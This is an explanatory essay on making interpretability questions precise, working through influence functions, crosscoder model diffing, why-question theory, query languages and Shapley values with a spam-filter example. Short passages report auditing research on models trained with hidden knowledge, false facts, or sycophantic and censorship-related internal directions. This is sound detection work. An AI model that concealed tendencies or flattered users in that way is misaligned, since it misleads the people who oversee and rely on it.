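### Lipton's categories as questions

One can write a list of questions without first imagining a user. Writers on AI safety had earlier done so by turning Lipton's categories into questions to ask about a model.

| Lipton's category | As a question |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | Can a person work through the model's steps? |
| Decomposability | Does each part of the model make sense by itself? |
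| Algorithmic transparency | Does the training algorithm guarantee anything about its result? |
| Explanation in words | Can the system give reasons for its output afterwards? |
| Visualisation and local explanation | Which parts of the input were important for the output? |
| Explanation by example | Which training examples does the model treat as similar to this input? |

The six questions make some disagreements easier to resolve. For example, a filter might give each email the label of the most similar email in its training data. Its procedure fits in one sentence, and one can always find which stored email determined a label. But with a million stored emails, the filter is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, so it seems uninterpretable. With the six questions, one can record these facts separately instead of combining them into a single verdict.

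Other questions appear in neither Lipton's categories nor Alice's list. Which emails fool the filter but not a person? How easily can spammers exploit it after its release? Does it report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong? A mail provider would probably want these answered before any of Alice's.

Rephrasing a category as a question does not make it precise, though. "Does each part make sense by itself?" is nearly as open to dispute as "Is the model decomposable?", and "important for the output" has several meanings that can lead to different answers.

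### Why this email?

The elimination is weakest at Alice's first question, why the filter classified her email as spam. When Renftle and colleagues introduce the question, they give two ordinary answers. One is that the email comes from a certain domain, if that is what the filter uses to detect spam. The other is the counterfactual explanation that changing a few words would have made the filter accept the email. Explanation methods can provide both answers. A few pages later, Renftle and colleagues interpret the question as being about data collection and training, and exclude it because explanation methods ignore how engineers created the model.

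Alice's question is ambiguous because she could reasonably mean either interpretation. The exclusion works only for the second, so explanation methods can answer one version of her question.

Some methods trace a prediction back to the training data. When Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to machine learning in 2017, they wrote that earlier methods explained predictions in terms of the model, while they wanted to explain where the model came from. They did this by estimating how much each training example had affected a prediction.

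One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows why this is a separate question. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had, and the model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Checking the weight the model gave to being a child didn't help explain the errors, because 14 of the 127 attributes had larger weights. But when they computed influences for one of the wrong predictions, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

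The model here was linear with named inputs, so a simple function of interpreted attributes was available from the start. That function already answered the core question, but it didn't reveal the cause of the errors.

Koh and Liang tested the method on a spam filter. They reversed the labels of 10% of the 4,147 training emails and simulated a person checking the labels, starting with the most influential emails. This found the wrong labels faster than checking emails at random or starting with those on which the filter had the largest error.

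### A different question from the expected one

What influence functions measure is less clear for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates with the effect of removing a training example and retraining from scratch. The two matched well for a linear classifier but poorly for neural networks.

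Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which for most networks were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The other three arise because the estimate describes a different experiment.

- Retraining begins from random parameters, whereas the estimate begins from the parameters that the network already has. A network can reach many different solutions, depending on where it starts.
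- Engineers add a term to the calculation to keep it stable, and this term has the effect of holding the parameters close to their present values.
- Engineers usually stop training a network before its error is as low as possible. Training again changes the network partly because it trains for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing example.

The second difference is easy to see in symbols. Removing example $z$ and adjusting the network under this restriction means finding the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

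$$J(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{N}L(z, \theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average error on all $N$ training examples, $L(z,\theta)$ is the error on the removed example, and $\theta^{*}$ stands for the present parameters. The last term is a penalty for moving away from them. With $\lambda = 0$ and a random start, this is ordinary retraining.

Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely match the effect of removing an example while trying to keep the network's predictions consistent with its current ones. They conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", and that these answers are still useful for finding mislabelled examples.

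This weakens the claim that explanation methods ignore a model's origins, but it is some of the best evidence for stating which question a method answers. Researchers had called influence functions fragile because their estimates failed to predict the results of retraining. The label "explanation by training example" would not have revealed the problem, because it fits both experiments equally well.

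Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar gap in language models. They trained one model with sentences that had a particular property, such as a certain grammatical construction, and another with all such sentences removed. They then took the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

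For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, a correct sentence had to mention both Paris and France, and the best result was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, one of the leading methods mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one of the two.

Influence functions may still have judged the influence of those sentences correctly. A sentence about Paris alone may have made "France" a more probable answer. Removing the evidence for facts that each model had a fair chance to learn reduced accuracy on them by only three or four percentage points, so models often seem to get such facts right indirectly. The models were also small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). But someone who wants to know where the model read something will be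 disappointed by a method that finds which sentences made the output more likely.

### How two models differ

Renftle and colleagues dismiss the comparison between two filters because they think the answer is almost always no. They conclude that two complex models compute different functions because their parameters will differ. This doesn't follow, since, as they say themselves, different parameters can represent the same function. For example, a layer of 100 neurons has more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, each of which gives a different list of parameters but the same outputs.

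The conclusion is probably right anyway, since separately trained networks rarely agree on every input. But it would hardly satisfy Alice. If her provider replaces an old filter, she may want to know how often the new one disagrees with it, and this can be estimated even when both are black boxes. If the two filters disagreed on 0.1% of her mail, the chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 random emails would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So 3,000 agreements in a row are good evidence that the filters disagree on less than 0.1% of her mail.

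She may also want to know what the difference is. Koh and Liang compared two image classifiers that both correctly identified a photograph of a fish but had used their training data very differently. One was a neural network and the other a simpler model that relies on the similarity between pictures. For the simpler model, the influential training images were those whose pixels resembled the photograph's. The network had learned to recognize the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some of the training images that helped it most were of dogs.

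Recent work on language models looks for such differences without knowing in advance what they are. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to the way programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of reading all the code again. They run two models on the same text, record the internal activity of each, and train a third system, a crosscoder, to reconstruct both recordings from a common dictionary of features. Their version of the crosscoder reserves some features for each model:

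$$\text{activity of A} \approx \text{shared features} + \text{features of A only}$$

$$\text{activity of B} \approx \text{shared features} + \text{features of B only}$$

Without this division, training tends to favour shared features, because one feature can then reduce the error for both models.

A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revealed a Qwen feature connected with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Raising or lowering its activity changed how much the model censored its replies and sided with the Chinese government. A feature found only in Llama made the model assert American superiority. Another comparison revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

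These findings need some caution, because the crosscoder assigns features to one model by design, whether or not the other model has something similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to carry each feature across, and asked a language model to judge whether the feature had the same effect there. The features from their crosscoder were more often untranslatable than those from an ordinary one. They also tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of the 102 than competing methods did, but usually with more false alarms. They accept this because a safety auditor would rather check a few false alarms than miss a real difference.

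*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a version of it trained further on a narrow task. In ten test cases, including models that had learned false facts, the method isolated internal directions that caused the new behaviour. It did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as methods that don't use them.

In their core question, Renftle and colleagues ask for a simple function that represents one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken produce no such function for either of their models, and the advantage of their method is that they don't need one. One could defend Renftle and colleagues by saying that "this model has a feature for refusing copyrighted text" is a description in interpreted attributes. It is, but it isn't a function that represents the model.

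### Names for internal features

Work on naming a network's internal features fits the core question better because it directly attempts translation. Renftle and colleagues drew most of the examples in their review of this work from image classifiers, and they saw its main limitation as the need for large collections of pictures in which people had already labeled the concepts. Researchers no longer need such collections. Anthropic found its features in Claude 3 Sonnet without a list of concepts to look for, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used automated methods to describe the features of their crosscoder.

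Automatic descriptions of features can be wrong, so Jiralerspong and Bricken check them by changing a feature's activity and observing the output. Raising the activity of the feature they named "American exceptionalism" had the expected effect, but lowering it produced no behaviour that they could interpret. The name is therefore a good description of what the feature can do when amplified, but there is less evidence that it describes what the feature does in normal use.

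The dictionary also has gaps. Jiralerspong and Bricken took three directions in Llama's internal activity that other researchers' method associates with sycophancy, evil or hallucination, and compared them with 131,072 features. No feature had a similarity above 0.38 to any of the three, where 1 means an identical direction. This suited their purpose, because they wanted directions that the crosscoder had not already learned, but it also shows that a very large dictionary can lack a single feature for something as easy to name as sycophancy. They could still transfer the sycophantic direction to Qwen by combining several shared features.

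Translation of this kind only partly answers the core question. A feature for scam emails is only one component of a filter. To represent the whole filter as a simple function, someone would also need to know how the named features combine to produce a label and how much of the filter's behaviour depends on unnamed features.

### The recommendation without the elimination

Renftle and colleagues' narrower claim, in the 2022 version of their paper, is that current algorithms can answer only one of the questions. The later version also words it more weakly, saying that algorithms "primarily" address one question and that "almost all" of them contribute to it. The weaker wording fairly describes surrogate models, LIME, SHAP and rule lists, which made up most of the field they reviewed. The stronger wording is false, because influence functions were already a counterexample when they wrote it.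 Denying that influence functions are explanation methods would make the claim true only by definition, and Bae and colleagues class them as interpretability methods.

A more serious problem is that the core question is too broad for the purpose Renftle and colleagues have in mind. In a footnote, they count feature attributions and counterfactual explanations as surrogate models, because one can view both as approximations of a model near one input. Both methods therefore answer the core question, but they can give a charity with a blocked newsletter different advice, as they would for the prize email. If a company advertised that its product "answers the core question", the charity would know little more than if the company had called it "explainable".

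The general recommendation doesn't depend on how many questions explanation methods answer. The counterexamples support it, because in each case researchers learned something by asking a narrower question than the one Alice began with. They asked which training examples would have changed this output, or what the new model represents that the old one does not.

Stating the question also makes a method easier to test. A company could replace "explainable" with this sentence: "For any blocked email, the product lists up to three changes to the text that would have let it through." The charity can make one of the changes, resend the newsletter and see whether it arrives. It can also see what the company has not promised, such as information about how the filter treats charities in general.

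Stating the question would also help a company that offers to trace a filter's decisions to training emails. The company would have to say whether it means emails that resemble the blocked one, emails whose removal before training would have changed the label, or emails whose removal would change the label if engineers only adjusted the existing filter. Bae and colleagues found that a method can be accurate about the effect of adjusting an existing model but wrong about the effect of removing data before training.

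## How to make a question precise

A question can be as vague as the label "interpretable". Renftle and colleagues gave two kinds of answer to "Why did the filter mark this email as spam?", one about what the email contains and one about how engineers trained the filter. A company that promises to answer this question without choosing between them has promised very little. Philosophers worked on this ambiguity long before it mattered to machine learning. Computer scientists have since tried to reduce it by collecting questions from users and by writing questions as formulas.

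### The parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He argues that the same words can express different questions in different contexts, and he represents each question by three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact someone asks about. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation $R$ determines what kind of thing counts as a reason.

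His example is a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer who asks why it warped may want to know why this conductor warped and not another, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. She may be asking for the events that led to the warping, for a standing condition such as a magnetic field, or for the function the warping serves.

The prize email came from a sender outside the recipient's address book. Its spam probability was 0.90 with the word "prize" and 0.65 without it.

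| Part that changes | Question | A right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting question) | Which change would have made the label "not spam" rather than "spam"? | Having the sender in the address book |
| Topic | Why is the probability 0.90 rather than 0.65? | The email contains "prize" |
| Contrast | Why did the filter block this email and not the one that the same sender sent last month? | This one contains a link and "prize", and last month's contained neither |
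| Contrast | Why is the label "spam" rather than "promotions"? | The filter has only two labels |
| Relevance relation | What in the training data led to "spam" rather than "not spam"? | People had labelled emails such as "Claim your reward" as spam |
| Relevance relation | What is the point of labelling such an email "spam" rather than "not spam"? | The provider wants to protect its customers from fraud |

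"It contains 'prize'" correctly answers the question about 0.65 but not the starting question, because the filter would have blocked the email even without that word. The address book answers the starting question but cannot explain why the filter treated two emails from the same sender differently.

Miller takes the distinction between training and purpose from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?" Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. In a spam filter, an engineer chose the threshold of 0.50 for a reason, but training produced the weight of "prize", so the question of what that weight is for may have no answer.

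Some questions have no answer because they assume something false. Van Fraassen defines a why-question as one that presupposes that its topic is true, that every alternative in the contrast class is false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. A charity might ask why the filter blocked its newsletter and not a rival's. If the filter blocked both, the right response is to tell the charity that. Explanation methods do not make such corrections by themselves. LIME will return word weights for any email, including one that the filter accepted and a mail server later lost.

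Van Fraassen also suggests how to compare answers, though he has less confidence in this part of his theory. A good answer is probably true, favours the topic over its alternatives, and does not become irrelevant once a better answer is known. He illustrates the last condition with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Within each department the rates were about the same, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. If the university rejected Janet, who applied to the history department, her choice of department therefore explains the rejection better than her being a woman does.

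The same thing can happen with a filter that blocks 30% of mail from bulk-mailing services and 2% of other mail, whoever the sender is. If charities send 80% of their mail through such services and everyone else sends 10%, the filter blocks 24.4% of charity mail and 4.8% of the rest. The mailing service is then a better explanation for a blocked newsletter than "the sender is a charity", though that also looks like a good one. A regulator who asks whether charities lose a larger share of their mail than other senders should still hear that they do, because she is asking a different question.

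The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation. If any relation will do, someone could choose one that makes the positions of the planets relevant to a death. When the explanation is of a model, the company could pick the relation after seeing which answer suits it. "We want to protect our customers" is a true answer to one version of the charity's question, but it doesn't help the charity get its newsletter delivered. Fixing the relation before anyone computes an answer prevents this, though it does not settle what makes a relation legitimate in general.

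### Contrasts that people leave out

People seldom state the contrast they have in mind when they ask why. *Explainable AI* (2017), a short paper by Miller and colleagues, reports that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who study explanation think every why-question has one, stated or not. Van Fraassen asks why Adam ate the apple. Eve's offer might explain why he ate an apple rather than a pear, but his motives explain why he ate it rather than refusing. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* makes the same point by showing that "because he was hungry" answers some versions of the question but not others.

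In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) distinguish "Why is the decision made?" from the question of why a model decided differently about two similar cases. They point out that the most relevant variables might be the same for several cases, and a list of those variables would then not explain how the cases differ.

A contrast can make a question easier to answer, because one needs to know only the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. *Explainable AI* credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). Miller's survey gives an example using a table of arthropods. A bee and a fly both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so none of these can explain why a classifier labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly". That leaves the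 stinger and the number of wings.

Often more than one difference remains. In the same table, a spider differs from a beetle in its legs and eyes, and it lacks compound eyes and wings. When a person in Miller's imagined dialogue asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program mentions only the legs. This matches another of his findings, that people expect one or two causes selected from a possibly infinite number, and that biases affect the selection.

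A short answer is easier to use, but even when the question names a contrast, the person selecting what to include may choose a difference the model doesn't use. The table describes how the animals differ, but a trained classifier might use only the wings. If so, someone who selects the legs because people find them natural gives an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Anyone asking a precise question should therefore ask for a difference that changes the model's output, and say how many such differences the answer may list.

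### Explaining something to someone

Van Fraassen's theory covers only why-questions, but "What data did the filter learn from?" is also a request for an explanation. Peter Achinstein's theory covers it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Achinstein thinks that explaining is something one person does for another. The speaker answers a question, which may begin with "who", "what", "when" or "where", intending to make the matter understandable by giving the listener knowledge of a correct answer.

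Achinstein adds that every explanation follows instructions, usually unspoken, from the person who asked. Someone who asks why the power has gone out in her house wants to get it back on. An account based on Maxwell's equations could be correct and still fail to follow her instructions. The same is true of a description of the filter's layers when the charity's editor asks about her newsletter.

A correct answer can also be useless to the listener. Achinstein does not count "186,000 miles per second" as explaining the speed of light, because the number is too large to compare with anything familiar. It is more helpful to say that light could circle the earth seven and a half times in a second. A spam probability of 0.90 has a similar defect. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, "about one in ten emails with this score is not spam" means the same thing and is easier for a recipient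 to weigh.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Achinstein's theory doesn't distinguish explanations that produce knowledge from those that only produce belief. This is a serious gap for machine learning, where people have often believed false explanations. Knowing the audience helps an engineer choose the form of an answer, but she needs a separate test of whether the answer is true.

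### Questions collected from users

Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected the questions that people ask about context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to circumstances such as a user's location. They described scenarios to people recruited online and sorted the resulting questions into types, including "why", "why not", "how", "what if" and questions about certainty and control. In a related 2009 experiment with more than 200 participants, Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that people understood a system better when told why it had done something than when told why it had not done something else.

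That result suggests that contrast doesn't always help. One possible reason is that a why-not explanation describes only one alternative, while a test of understanding covers the whole system.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built on these types for machine learning. (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller, who wrote the survey.) They worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer and had four more experts review the result. They also added questions about a model's data, output and performance. The resulting "question bank" has nine categories, which would apply to a spam filter roughly as follows.

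| Category | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|
| How | How does the filter sort mail in general? |
| Why | Why did it block this email? |
| Why not | Why didn't it accept this email? |
| What if | What would it do if the email had no link? |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would get the email accepted? |
| How to still be this | How much could the email change and still count as spam? |
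| Input | What emails did the filter learn from? |
| Output | What do its labels and scores mean? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on IBM's AI products. The practitioners first listed questions that their users would ask, then discussed cards that showed the categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 others as too specific to one product (for example, "what is the summary of the article?") and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms.

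The categories covered 73% of the questions, but this figure probably overstates their coverage. Some of the 170 questions came up after the practitioners had seen the cards, and all of them came from people who design for users, not from the users themselves. Still, the method turned up concerns that are easy to overlook when imagining a user, which is how Renftle and colleagues found Alice's seven questions. These concerns include the size of the training sample and whether it omitted important groups.

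The interviews also show why a category is not yet a precise question. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If bad weather is the cause, the customer can do nothing, but if the cause is minor, a phone call may fix it. When her users ask "why", they are therefore asking about causes they can act on. A feature attribution would show which inputs raised the prediction, but those inputs might not be causes of the delay.

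The table that matches methods to questions has the same weakness. It lists nine kinds of explanation method, and Liao and colleagues say that seven of them can answer "why", at least in some cases. Those seven include word weights, rules, similar examples and counterfactuals. A product team that knows its users ask "why" can therefore rule out only two of the nine.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later turned the question bank into a design procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Designers collect users' questions, then use them to choose a method, design the display and evaluate the result. The researchers tried the procedure on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. It is more useful than the list alone because designers return to the users' own questions when they evaluate the product.

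### Matching questions to people and texts

One could try to predict a person's question from their role, as Carlos Zednik does in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). He uses a division from the neuroscientist David Marr. Questions about what a system does and why concern its relation to the world. Questions about how it does so concern the steps of its computation, and questions about where concern the physical or structural components that carry out those steps. People who use a system or are subject to its decisions mostly need to know what it does and why. The engineers who build and repair it also need to know how and where.

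With an email filter, a recipient might learn that it blocks emails resembling known frauds, while an engineer looks for the component that responds to raffles. A person's role is a sensible first guide to what they want to know, but the practitioners whom Liao and colleagues interviewed mentioned many other influences, including the stakes, how much time the user has, and whether she is new to the system or has just seen a strange result. A charity's editor may first ask why one newsletter disappeared, then want to know how the filter works after a fifth disappears.

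Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, avoid choosing between questions. Following Achinstein, they measure how well a text answers a whole set of standard ones, such as "why", "how", "what for", "who" and "when". They apply each question type $q$ to each aspect $a$ of the subject and average the results:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{a \in A} P(q, a)$$

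Here $Q$ is the set of question types and $A$ the set of aspects. To compute $P(q,a)$, a program splits the text into small statements, uses a language model to estimate how closely each one matches the question, and adds up the estimates after removing near-duplicates.

In one example, the subject is heart disease, and its six aspects include "heart", "stroke" and "angina". The sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29. It scores highest on questions about causes and effects, with 0.57 for "why", and scores 0 for "who" and "when". A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scores 0. Sovrano and Vitali also report statistically significant support from two user studies with more than 190 participants, on systems for healthcare and finance.

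The score does not measure whether the text is correct. Changing the sentence to say that angina happens when the heart gets too much oxygen would probably leave its score about the same, because it would still look like an answer to "why". The average also rewards breadth, so a long document about a filter's makers, dates and purposes could score higher than one sentence that tells the charity which link to remove. Sovrano and Vitali call the equal weighting naive, but they think any other weighting would be subjective. Their metric could help a company find questions that its documentation has missed, but it cannot show that the company has answered the charity's question.

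### Questions written as formulas

Writing a question in logic can remove most of its ambiguity. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Báez and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOIL, a query language for models with yes-or-no inputs. The user writes a question as a formula, and a program evaluates it on the model, much as a database runs a search.

FOIL can describe a partial input, which leaves some attributes open. The expression $y \subseteq x$ means that $x$ agrees with $y$ on every attribute that $y$ specifies. $\text{Full}(x)$ means that $x$ leaves nothing open, and $\text{Pos}(x)$ means that the model gives the complete input $x$ the positive label, here "spam". One can then ask whether part of an email is enough to fix its label:

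$$\text{Full}(x) \land y \subseteq x \land \forall z\,\bigl[(y \subseteq z \land \text{Full}(z)) \rightarrow (\text{Pos}(z) \leftrightarrow \text{Pos}(x))\bigr]$$

In words, $y$ is part of the email $x$, and every complete email that shares that part gets the same label as $x$. Researchers call such a part a sufficient reason.

The five-node tree, which blocks mail from unknown senders if it contains "prize", is small enough to check by hand. We can add links as an attribute that the tree ignores and consider an email from an unknown sender that contains "prize" and a link. "Unknown sender and 'prize'" is a sufficient reason for the label "spam", because the label is the same with or without the link. Neither condition is sufficient alone, because the tree lets through emails from known senders that contain "prize" and emails from unknown senders that don't.

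A larger model has too many possible emails to list. If 30 attributes remain open, there are $2^{30}$ ways to fill them in, or about a billion. With a decision tree, a program can instead check only the leaves that the partial email could still reach, which takes at most a thousand checks even for the thousand-leaf tree. This method doesn't work for a neural network, because it has no leaves.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard three such questions are.

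| Question about one email | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Are these attributes enough to fix the label? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ attributes? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ attributes reverse the label? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows moderately with the size of the model. For the other entries, no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still. These are worst-case results, so a good program may still answer the question quickly for a particular network.

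"Give me a reason with nothing superfluous" and "give me the shortest reason" sound almost alike to a customer, but they can therefore require very different amounts of computation. To find a reason with nothing superfluous in a decision tree, a program can start with all of the email's attributes and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still fix the label. A different order might have produced a shorter reason, though, and finding the shortest one is the NP-complete problem.

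Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By this standard, decision trees and linear models are both more interpretable than neural networks. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model and hard for a tree, but counting how many completions of a partial email get the label "spam" is easy for a tree and hard for a linear model.

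A formula can be exact and still not express the question the user had in mind. "Every complete email" includes combinations of features that no one would send, and one absurd email is enough to disqualify a reason that holds for all real mail. Restricting the question to plausible emails requires a definition of "plausible", which brings back some of the vagueness. Arenas and colleagues later showed that FOIL also cannot express some important questions, and they designed other languages for decision trees.

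### Questions about a model's internal activity

FOIL needs inputs that people can name, but a large language model computes mostly with activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Newer tools translate these numbers into ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one approach in *LatentQA* (2024), and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended it in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

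An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept another model's activations as part of its input. For example, an engineer might record the activations of an email filter based on a language model at the last word of an email. She gives them to the oracle with a question in English, such as "Is the sender someone the recipient knows?", and the oracle returns an answer in English. Researchers train the oracle on many activations paired with questions whose answers they know.

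To test oracles on harder cases, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to have hidden knowledge or tendencies. The text the model was processing did not contain this information, so an oracle could not simply copy it. On four such tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that examine a model's internals.

This is good evidence that oracles can recover information from activations, but it does not show that each answer is reliable. An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a fluent guess. One check is to ask the same question with activations from an unrelated email, or with none. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not come from the activations.

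In 2026 Anthropic described the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no question. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. A low reconstruction error supports the description as a whole, but the description could still contain a false sentence that the second model ignores.

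Both tools are better at finding what information an activation contains than at showing what the model does with it. The activations might encode that the sender is a charity even if this has no effect on the label. To find out, an engineer has to change that part of the activations and see whether the label changes, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with their features. The questions "What does the model represent about the sender?" and "Would it have accepted the email if it had represented the sender differently?" therefore need different tests.

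### A template

Most of the confusion in these examples comes from a missing detail that someone could have supplied in a few words. Six entries are enough to specify many practical questions. The example is for a charity whose newsletter went to spam.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing that the answer describes | The version of the filter that handled the newsletter on 3 March |
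| Scope | The cases and changes that the answer covers | This newsletter, with up to three changes to its text |
| Contrast | The alternative to the actual result | The inbox rather than the spam folder |
| Permitted vocabulary | The terms that the answer may use, and what they mean | Words and links that are visible in the newsletter |
| Audience | The person who will use the answer, and for what | The charity's editor, who wants to get it delivered |
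| Test of a correct answer | An observation that could prove the answer wrong | The original goes to spam again, and the changed version arrives |

The object of a question is easy to leave out. A large weight for "prize" could describe one trained filter, most filters that the same training procedure would produce, or how useful the word is for detecting spam in general. The answers can differ, and the editor needs to know about the filter now blocking her mail.

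The words in the vocabulary need to be defined as well as listed. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a user who judges an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3. She may multiply the two and call it "small and round" to degree 0.27, but a model that combines the degrees differently would give her a different answer using the same words. For the newsletter, the company would have to say whether "prize" includes "prizes" and whether an image with a web address counts as a link.

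Van Fraassen's relevance relation has no row of its own because the scope, the vocabulary and the test together determine it. Here, only changes to visible text count as reasons, and only if they alter where the newsletter arrives. The test includes the original newsletter because the provider may have updated the filter in the meantime. If the original now reaches the inbox too, the edited version's delivery does not confirm that the company identified the right change.

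## One model, several questions, different answers

Researchers often leave out the object of a question too. Hase and Shen, who summarised 70 papers on interpretability in 2021, report that work on feature importance rarely says whether it explains one trained model, the models that a training procedure tends to produce, or the task itself. They say this is because researchers lack a common understanding of which procedure answers which question, and because they introduce new methods without a precise question in mind. As a result, it is hard to find more than a couple of papers with directly comparable results. Hase and Shen did not choose their papers at random or count how many left the object out, so their claim about the omission is an informed impression. The omission matters more when the answers differ more, and they can differ completely even for a tiny model.

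### Four measures of importance for one filter

Suppose every email has two yes-or-no attributes, "contains 'money'" and "comes from an unknown sender". So far, half of all emails have had both attributes and been spam, and the other half have had neither and not been spam. A trained filter outputs 1, for "spam", if an email contains "money", and 0 otherwise. It ignores the sender and has never made a mistake. How important was each attribute when the filter blocked an email that had both?

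A common way to answer is to compute Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the participants are the attributes, and the proceeds are the difference between the filter's output for this email, which is 1, and its average output, which is 0.5. One reveals the attributes one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For $n$ attributes, the value of attribute $i$ is

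$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of attributes that do not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when one knows only the attributes in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the attributes in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two attributes there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{money}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{money}) - v(\text{none})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{sender})\bigr]$$

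The formula does not specify what to do with the attributes that are still hidden. One can vary them independently of the known ones, so that an email from an unknown sender contains "money" half the time, because half of all emails do. Or one can condition them on the known ones, so that an email from an unknown sender always contains "money", as it does in the data.

| What one knows about the email | Expected output, varying independently | Expected output, conditioning on the data |
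|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It contains "money" | 1 | 1 |
| The sender is unknown | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ in one entry, which changes the result. Varying the attributes independently gives "money" $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)=0.5$ and the sender 0. Conditioning on the data gives "money" $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1)=0.25$ and the sender also 0.25, although the filter never uses the sender.

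We can also ask about the training procedure. Nothing in the data favours "money" over the sender, so we assume the algorithm is equally likely to pick either one. Under the independent version, half of the resulting filters have the values (0.5, 0) and half have (0, 0.5), so the average is (0.25, 0.25). Conditioning gave the same values, but for a different reason. If engineers changed the algorithm to always pick "money", the average would become (0.5, 0), while the conditioned values would stay at (0.25, 0.25).

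Finally, one can remove an attribute and train again. Without "money", training produces a filter that uses the sender and is still right every time. Removing the sender instead also leaves accuracy unchanged, so by this measure the importance is (0, 0). The attributes are still useful, because removing both would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%.

| Calculation | "Money" | Unknown sender | Question that it answers |
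|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, varying attributes independently | 0.5 | 0 | How much does this filter's output depend on each input? |
| Shapley values, conditioning on the data | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much does knowing each attribute tell someone about this filter's output? |
| The independent version, averaged over training runs | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much do filters from this procedure depend on each input, on average? |
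| Loss of accuracy after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | Does a filter for this task need the attribute if it has the other one? |

All four rows are correct. Someone who wants the email delivered needs the first row, because deleting "money" will work and being added to the recipient's address book won't. An engineer who wants to stop collecting data about senders needs the last row.

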